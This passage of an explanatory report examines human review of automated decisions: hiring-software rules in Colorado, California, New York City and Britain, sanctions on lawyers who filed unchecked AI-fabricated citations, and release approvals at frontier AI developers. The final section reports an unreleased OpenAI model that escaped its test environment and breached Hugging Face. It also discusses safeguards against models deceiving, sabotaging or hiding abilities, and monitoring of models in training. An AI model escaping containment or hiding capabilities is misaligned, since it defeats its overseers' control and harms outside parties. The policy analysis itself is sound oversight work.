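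The statute defines this later review in more detail than the ICO defines meaningful involvement. The employer must designate a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the available relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer also needs to know the software's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors that produced the result.

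This shifts human attention from the candidates at the top of the ranking to some of those below. It should take much less time than reading every application, because most people will not ask for a review. If 490 candidates are rejected and 5 per cent of them ask, the share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal, the employer would have about 25 reviews. At 20 minutes each, they would take a little over eight hours. The weakness, as at Cigna, is that rejected candidates who do not ask get no review, however wrong their scores were.

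The notice therefore has to tell people enough to make asking worthwhile. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, required employers to describe the role of any human reviewers as well as the software's. In one sample notice, an employee learned that software had helped decide against her promotion and that "two human reviewers" had reviewed the decision. The notice gave her performance scores and a technical assessment as the main reasons, and she could check both. It left out what the reviewers had read and whether they could have disagreed, so it would have described a nominal review in the same words.

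Employers must provide the later review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, the adopted rules list four factors: the possible harm to the person, the cost of the review, whether it is technically feasible, and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must support its decision with specific evidence.

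That burden should stop a company from refusing simply because reviews are inconvenient. But the last factor is a problem because a company that bought software to replace its recruiters may truthfully report that it has few qualified people left. If the attorney general accepts that as a sufficient reason, companies would owe less review the more they automated.

A job candidate may wait 30 days for the explanation and another 45 for the review, and by then the employer may have hired someone else. The October draft would have required employers to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected inaccurate data. A pause may be practical for a loan or an apartment, but an employer is unlikely to hold a vacancy open for two and a half months. The review may therefore do more for the candidate's next application to the same company.

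### Objections and the lawsuit

Business groups objected to the presumption while the rules were still in draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked the department to narrow it to the standard in the statute. The technology industry group CCIA had objected to the statute itself in *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), calling its threshold much lower than that of California, which regulates only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions.

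The statute's wording gives the Chamber's objection some support. Material influence requires the output to affect the outcome, and a manager can look at a score that has no effect on the decision. Speakers at the 26 October hearing disagreed about this situation, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Some argued that when an independent review and the software reach the same answer, the state should ask whether the person relied on the software before treating it as an influence.

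Reliance is hard to prove because it happens in the manager's head and the evidence of it is in the employer's files. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the manager was thinking, roughly as a New York City inspector must. The legislature expressly allowed presumptions about material influence, so the department had the power to adopt one. The case for the rule is strongest if a careful employer would already have the evidence needed to rebut the presumption.

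Crenshaw's practical complaints are easier to accept. The rules were due to take effect almost as soon as they were final, and the department had offered only a non-binding statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber asked for at least 12 months to comply, a grace period or staged deadlines. It also asked the department to publish an estimate of compliance costs. An employer cannot reconstruct how its managers used scores last year, so it needs time to start keeping records before anyone asks for them.

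The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in filing comments that urged the department to adopt stronger rules, and its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing. Consumer advocates there opposed changes that would have weakened people's position after an adverse decision. They also have reason to worry about enforcement, because a rejected candidate cannot sue under the new law.

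Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado act. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. If an employer privately decides it can rebut the presumption and sends no notices, it may never have to show anyone its evidence. Colorado would then have some of New York City's problem, though employers must keep records of their compliance for three years.

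The presumption also determines only whether the law's duties apply. A candidate who believes a ranking discriminated against her still has to bring a claim under anti-discrimination law, as the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* has done against a maker of hiring software. Senate Bill 26-189 leaves those claims intact and requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to relative responsibility. It also voids contract terms making one of them pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception protecting developers whose customers used a tool in unintended ways.

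A lawsuit may delay enforcement of Colorado's new law. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the law that Senate Bill 26-189 replaced (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the federal court in Colorado to block the new law, which would give it until 17 December. A court order prevents the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The law still takes effect on 1 January, but in early December nobody knew when a company might first face a penalty under it.

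### California's two approaches

California's rules on automated decisions start to bind businesses on the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California's privacy regulator first proposed to cover software that substantially "facilitated" a human decision, but in 2025 it narrowed the rules to software that replaces or substantially replaces one. Software substantially replaces a human decision when a business uses its output without human involvement.

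The regulator then defined human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. *Algorithmic Bosses*, a set of training slides from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, gives a test with the same elements and adds that rubber-stamping does not count.

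This makes California's standard clearer than New York City's, because an employer has to consider both what the reviewer did and how much weight the score carried. But the employer is again the first to judge whether the rules apply. An analysis also takes time, and the definition doesn't separately require that the reviewer have enough of it.

If California's rules do apply, a business must explain its use of the software in advance and let people opt out, with some exceptions. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, according to the National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*. Human review can therefore keep a decision outside the rules if it happens before the decision is made, or replace the right to opt out if it happens afterwards.

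The four laws can be compared by applying them to the employer with 500 applicants, leaving aside exemptions and the size of the business.

| Law | The 50 applications the manager reads in full | The 300 rejected at a glance |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Outside the law if the score has no more weight than some other factor | Probably inside the law, because the score is in effect the only factor |
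| Britain | Human decisions, if the manager can change the result | Solely automated, so the safeguards apply |
| California | Outside the rules, if the manager understands the score, analyses it with other information and can depart from it | Inside the rules, because the manager analyses nothing else |
| Colorado | Inside the law unless the employer can show an independent review | Inside the law, with little or no evidence to rebut the presumption |

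All four laws probably cover the 300 quick rejections. They differ in what happens if the employer disagrees or says nothing. In New York City and California, the employer can decide that its manager's role is enough, and a regulator has to find out that it isn't. Britain's regulator has announced that it will not accept a glance as enough. Only Colorado assumes that the software mattered even for the 50 applications the manager read properly, so it requires the most paperwork from employers whose managers review applications carefully.

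California's Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, targets employers that rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. An employer could argue that it did not rely "solely" on the system because a team had looked at each case, as Uber did in Amsterdam. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, proposed to address this by requiring a person to investigate and find other evidence before the employer acts on the system's output. A manager dismissing one worker has far fewer files to read than a recruiter with 500 applicants, so the employer would have less excuse for skipping the investigation.

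## Lawyers who signed AI-written filings without checking them

The rules of American federal courts define in advance what a lawyer's approval means, whereas a regulator has to work out afterwards how much thought a recruiter gave to clicking "reject". Under *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, as published by Counsel Stack, at least one lawyer must sign every written motion, and the court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

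The signature is therefore an approval step. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that she has made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. If she signs without looking up the citations and they are fake, she breaches the rule by signing, even if an AI or another person wrote them.

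Rule 11 once expressly stated that a signature certified that the signer had read the filing. According to the note in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, the committee that revised the rule in 1993 dropped those words because the new duties "obviously" required reading. That may not be obvious to lawyers. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that they often sign without considering what signing means.

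Good faith is not a complete defence. In *Seither Cherry Quad v. Oakland Automation USA* (2025), a federal court in Michigan found that a lawyer had not submitted faulty citations in bad faith, but held that it could still sanction him under Rule 11. Courts disagree about whether bad faith must be proved when the judge, rather than the other side, raises the problem. Requiring that proof makes it harder to punish a lawyer who was honest but careless.

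### Signers who trusted a colleague

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for legal research because his research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He was not admitted to practise in the court hearing the claim, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had not read the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist. When challenged, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

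In *Mata*, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. Damien Charlotin notes in his public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the judge punished their failure as gatekeepers and their decision to "double down" as well as the original error. The ruling therefore left open how a court would treat a signer who had trusted a colleague and admitted the mistake at once.

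*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) involved larger firms. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who put its research into a brief. They did not know he had used AI and did not ask, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. A special master, appointed by the court to handle disputes over evidence, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs. He treated the failure as collective and sanctioned no individual lawyer.

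In another 2025 case, a lawyer named Millan signed a contract lawyer's work without checking it and told the court that he saw no ethical violation. In the ruling, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes, the judge wrote that Millan was mistaken and that supervising lawyers share responsibility for the work of those under them.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the law firm Butler Snow was defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of its lawyers, William Cranford, drafted two routine motions. His supervisor Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for typos and grammar, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added.

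William Lunsford, who led the practice group, had his name on both motions but did not review the first. He "briefly scanned" the second on a Sunday night and approved it within about fifteen minutes, relying on Reeves having already gone through it.

These lawyers had legal databases and the authority to remove a citation, and Judge Anna Manasco thought even a spot check would have exposed the problem. But each lawyer thought checking was someone else's job. Adding a reviewer can weaken a review, because everyone else has more reason to assume the work is sound. The habit had probably lasted because it rarely caused trouble. When 28 lawyers from an outside firm later checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, they found no other fabricated ones.

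Reeves asked to take the blame alone, but Judge Manasco reprimanded all three men, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She also ordered them to send her ruling to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. She did not sanction two lawyers whose names were on the motions but who had taken no part in them, so a printed name alone was not enough to justify sanctions. Nor did she sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023 and required them to verify AI output.

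Rule 11 did not apply because it exempts motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The judge relied instead on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and found that making no effort to check was equivalent. That is a severe reading of Cranford's conduct, since he did not know about ChatGPT and was following his team's normal practice, but it makes it hard for a signer to use a colleague's seniority as a defense.

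English courts have no Rule 11 and enforce a lawyer's duties to the court mainly through professional regulators. In June 2025, two senior judges dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v. Haringey*. In the first, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had drafted and signed a claim citing five cases that did not exist, and a law centre had submitted it. She denied using AI. The judges thought her conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, partly because she was junior. They referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators, and wanted her regulator to consider whether her supervisors had done their job.

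In the second case, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the judges referred him to his regulator as well. They told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such filings. This goes further than Judge Manasco, who judged a firm by the warnings it had issued.

### Harsher penalties

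In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered judgment against the defendant in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, because its lawyer had cited fake cases. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases in one of his briefs did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more papers with fake cases, one of them in response to the judge's demand for an explanation. In October Failla ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

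If the lawyer had looked up ten of the 60 cases at random, he would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. Spot checks work less well when fakes are rare. With a single fake among 58 citations, a lawyer who checked ten at random would have only a 17 per cent chance of finding it.

A lawyer in Illinois claimed to be in that position. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that a partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer reviewed the brief but did not think his final review included checking cases. He argued that only one of the 58 cases it cited was a problem. The other side then identified 14 places where the brief misrepresented what a case had decided. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and an individual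 lawyer $10,000. Unlike Butler Snow, this firm did not avoid a penalty by pointing to a policy that required lawyers to check AI output.

Courts have also had to decide how to treat local counsel, who are admitted to a particular court and sponsor colleagues from elsewhere. They may do little more than sign the filings. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, lawyers on both sides filed hallucinated citations, and Judge Sharion Aycock warned of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". She fined two Mississippi lawyers $1,000 each and the other two $2,500 and $3,500, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. She also removed all four from the case in June 2026 and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*.

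A Delaware judge was more forgiving towards a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the lawyer and two colleagues had all broken the professional rules, but only the colleagues had to pay $3,000. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas likewise found that all five lawyers for the company Lexos had broken Rule 11 by signing, but it released one of them from further sanctions. In these cases, relying on a colleague may reduce a lawyer's penalty, but the lawyer has still broken the rules.

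Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer let others use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief with his typed signature still contained a chatbot's offer of "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court imposed a financial penalty on him and his client and referred him for discipline. In June 2026 it granted another request for sanctions over later filings, nearly all of which showed signs of AI fabrication.

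Government lawyers have made the same mistake. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court publicly reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor who had filed an AI-drafted brief with invented quotations. The court would ordinarily have imposed a harsher sanction because he had not been candid, but it considered the damage already done to his career.

### When the client or an expert signs

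Mohan Pauliah, a former assistant professor, sued the University of Mississippi Medical Center over his dismissal. To keep his lawsuit going, he signed a declaration of more than 40 pages describing what witnesses had said under questioning. Many of the quotations were invented, though they came with references to the transcripts. In his December 2025 order, excerpted in eDiscovery Today's *Multiple Fabricated Quotations* (2026), Judge Carlton Reeves observed that AI had hallucinated the facts rather than the law.

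Pauliah and his lawyer, Mr Begley, each said the other had written much of the declaration. Pauliah eventually admitted he had used AI for part of it and had not reviewed it before signing. Begley accepted that he had a duty to review whatever his client prepared. Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts* reports that the judge found Begley's failure to do so "hard to fathom", because Begley had questioned the witnesses himself and had the transcripts.

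Begley had to pay the other side $4,000 and take a course on AI hallucinations, and Pauliah had to pay $1,000. The lawyer's duty to check did not excuse the client who had vouched for the contents. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly held in *Business Guides* (1991) that, under Rule 11, a client who chooses to sign a court paper must make a reasonable inquiry even if they have a lawyer.

Unchecked AI citations can also discredit expert witnesses. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a Washington State case in which a lawyer helped prepare her experts' reports and admitted that two AI tools had produced the false citations. The experts apparently hadn't verified them either. The judge excluded one expert's report because the fake citations had destroyed his credibility, so the lawyer's client lost that evidence.

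### What the number of cases says about deterrence

Charlotin's database counts rulings in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material hallucinated by AI, usually fake citations. It excludes fake citations unrelated to AI and mere allegations, though Charlotin includes some allegations at his discretion. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI.

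Earlier totals from Charlotin and from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases* (2025) show how quickly the list has grown.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Judge Manasco argued in 2025 that fines and embarrassment could not be effective deterrents, because there were so many cases of fake citations. She may be right, but the number of cases can't establish that. If twice as many people use AI to write court papers with the same care, the number of fake citations will roughly double. Measuring deterrence would require knowing what share of AI-assisted filings contain fake citations, but nobody records how many AI-assisted filings there are.

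Courts and opponents may also have become better at spotting fake citations. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the increase, because people would then also have found more cases from 2023 and 2024. But lawyers have little reason to reread the citations in a lawsuit that has ended, so old fakes could easily remain undiscovered.

The pace of new cases has not risen since the end of 2025. If AI use kept growing, the rate of fakes per filing may have fallen, which is consistent with deterrence. But the list depends on contributors, who may be able to add only so many cases. Rulings also come months after the filings. The *Flycatcher* judgment of February 2026 concerned papers from the previous summer, so the effect of 2026's harsher penalties would barely show yet.

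Ochsner notes in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that many of the people in the database have no lawyer, so the threat of professional discipline does not deter them. They may also be unable to open the cases they need to verify, and Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* recommends that courts provide free access to those cases. Among 114 American cases involving lawyers' filings, Stanford CIS found that 90 per cent of the firms were small or solo practices. Lawyers in these practices are less likely to have a colleague who can check their work.

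Ignorance of the risks is a less likely explanation at large firms. Lawyers at both Butler Snow and the Illinois firm had published articles about the dangers of AI, including the Illinois partner who used ChatGPT. Even a lawyer who knows that a draft contains errors may not check the corrected version. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000.

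Florida now requires filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The wording may remind some lawyers to check, but others could sign the statement as carelessly as they signed the brief. Butler Snow responded more concretely by promising a procedure in which someone reviews every citation before filing, which at least makes the check a separate task.

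### Judges who issued orders with the same errors

Rule 11 binds lawyers and the parties to a lawsuit, but not judges. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. According to the state's motion, quoted by Ropes & Gray, his order named the wrong parties, quoted words that were not in the law and relied on four people's declarations that were not in the case file. He replaced the order but at first refused to explain the errors, ruling that he did not have to (Smith, 2025, *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI*).

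Judge Wingate and Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey explained what had happened in letters made public in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked them about AI. Judge Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft his order. Judge Neals, who had withdrawn a securities ruling that contained false quotations, wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research against his chambers' policy. Both judges said their staff had released a draft before the usual review, which includes checking citations. Judge Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

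According to the two judges, the errors got through because people bypassed the review, not because a reviewer missed them. But an order takes effect under the judge's name, and the parties could not have known that the judge had not finished reviewing it. Neither judge faced penalties comparable to the fines and referrals that lawyers have received for similar mistakes.

A Georgia court's order in a murder case apparently included AI-hallucinated cases copied from the prosecutor's proposed order (Volokh, 2026, *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order*). The prosecutor had to answer questions about the fake cases before the state's Supreme Court.

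Judge Wingate told Grassley that a second law clerk would now review every draft before it reached him, and that his staff would attach a printout of each cited case. He can then check a citation without having to trust whoever added it.

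## Release approvals at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose models. Like Judge Wingate's chambers, they write the rules for their own approvals. They publish these rules in a safety framework, which describes the tests and approvals a model needs before release.

The executives who approve AI models can ask for any file and have all the authority they need, unlike the caseworker with 240 benefit claims. But they run companies that earn money by releasing models, and a competitor is often about to release one too.

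### Thresholds and tests

A framework sets capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model a serious risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

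OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, safeguards must also be in place during development. The framework did not specify those safeguards, and OpenAI promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified them.

Developers cannot tell from test scores alone whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also have to use judgement, and it matters more who decides when they rely on it more heavily. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

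### From test result to decision

At OpenAI, each model covered by the framework goes through automated tests. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or recommend deeper research, such as testing by outside experts.

For a High model, the group also considers a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the evidence that they work. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and may accept any remaining risk.

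The Safety Advisory Group therefore advises on releases but does not decide them. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In Baum and Laux's terms, the chief executive is the gate and the board is a supervisor with a switch, so a release goes ahead if the board does nothing.

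Anthropic bases its approvals on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, specialists at the company draft the report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to continue developing and deploying the models. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

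The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. An extra approval makes sense because a company can usually find a less careful competitor to compare itself with. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether the case relies on that argument heavily enough to need the extra approval.

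If Anthropic releases a model between two Risk Reports that is significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of the new model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving such releases, but the policy does not cover disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

A record of refusals would help show whether these approvals change anything. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is evidence that OpenAI's approval process can delay a release. To judge how well the process works, an outsider would also need to know how often the Safety Advisory Group had objected to a release and how often the chief executive had overruled it.

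### Two early disputes

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve the release of OpenAI's most powerful models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. An approval board offers little protection if one of its own members can bypass it, however careful its reviews are.

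OpenAI completed safety tests on GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024, but staff had only about a week for them. The Washington Post reported that the company had invited employees to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests may have been good enough to find a serious problem, but because the launch date was already fixed, anyone who found one would have had to persuade the company to cancel its plans.

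### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. In the model's system card, a report on its safety, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was treating it as High as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that a High cybersecurity rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

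OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to redirect suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The allegation did not concern these protections against malicious customers.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

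The wording gives each side some support. It favours the Midas Project in that the safeguards listed for a High cybersecurity model include protection against misalignment, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column of the table, which describes the risk. But the listed safeguard applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so whether OpenAI broke this promise may depend on how its own staff used the model rather than on the model's release to customers.

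An appendix also partly supports OpenAI. It lists evidence that a model cannot act autonomously as one way to show that the safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. On that reading, the requirement still applied, and OpenAI could rely on the model's lack of autonomy to meet it, but had to document the argument and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no regulator had publicly ruled on the allegation by early December. The state sued OpenAI in November over other events, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", including one in which an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

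### A model that escaped before release

In the incident that Bonta singled out, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A release approval could not have prevented this, because nobody had proposed to release the model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model either. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

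On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because much of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

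By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* set out stronger safeguards for Astra's release. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, in November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws that it also rated Critical.

OpenAI can defend this sequence because it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical when it paused only part of the work in August, and it described the safeguards before releasing the model. But it had to decide what its promise to halt development required after it had already built the model and wanted to sell it. A framework that settled this in advance would have given OpenAI less room to interpret the promise in its own favor.

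OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models in training is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed, and few companies would spend that much just to appear compliant. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves some doubt about when the group must take part.

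### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. A developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whereas before the law it risked little more than embarrassment. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that it would make developers "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks".

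New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's model, so it also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, does more to check whether companies keep their promises. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, regulators will depend mostly on incident reports, whistleblowers and what the companies publish.

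A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and far less for the largest developers. The Dutch fine against Uber was about 1.85 per cent of its revenue. The fine for one violation is therefore unlikely to exceed what a developer could earn by releasing a model early. Developers might worry more about an investigation, because it could reveal the reports and emails behind the approval, as the lawsuit over the humanities grants did.

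### Whether the laws reward vagueness

Companies have a reason to promise less if a law punishes them for breaking their promises but lets them choose what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought SB 53 required very little, since a developer basically only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

Breaches of precise promises are also the easiest to detect. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of tests three days after the three-month deadline in the first version of its policy. If it had promised only to test its models "regularly", it would have had no breach to disclose. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. The longer interval may have been a good idea, but it also made the promise easier to keep.

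Anthropic loosened its policy much more in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in narrower circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

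The timing of that rewrite is weak evidence that SB 53 caused it. The rewrite came less than eight weeks after the law took effect, which fits the idea that penalties encourage vagueness. But Anthropic said it made the change because the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused alone. It had also started replacing specific requirements with more flexible ones in October 2024, before anyone had introduced the bill. And the new version added duties, including the Risk Reports and, in some cases, outside review of them.

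The evidence is clearer that companies separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and the EU, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those obligations.

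The approval routes described above come from voluntary documents, so a developer accused of skipping an approval could argue that it was not part of the framework that SB 53 enforces. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a regulator might still be able to act against a developer that advertised an approval process it did not follow. That would be harder to prove than a plain breach of the framework.

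Independent audits may not solve this. Anthropic already commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not assess the quality of the company's decisions. If the Illinois auditors take the same approach, they could confirm that two people approved a Risk Report but not check whether the evidence justified the approval.

### Assessors inside the companies

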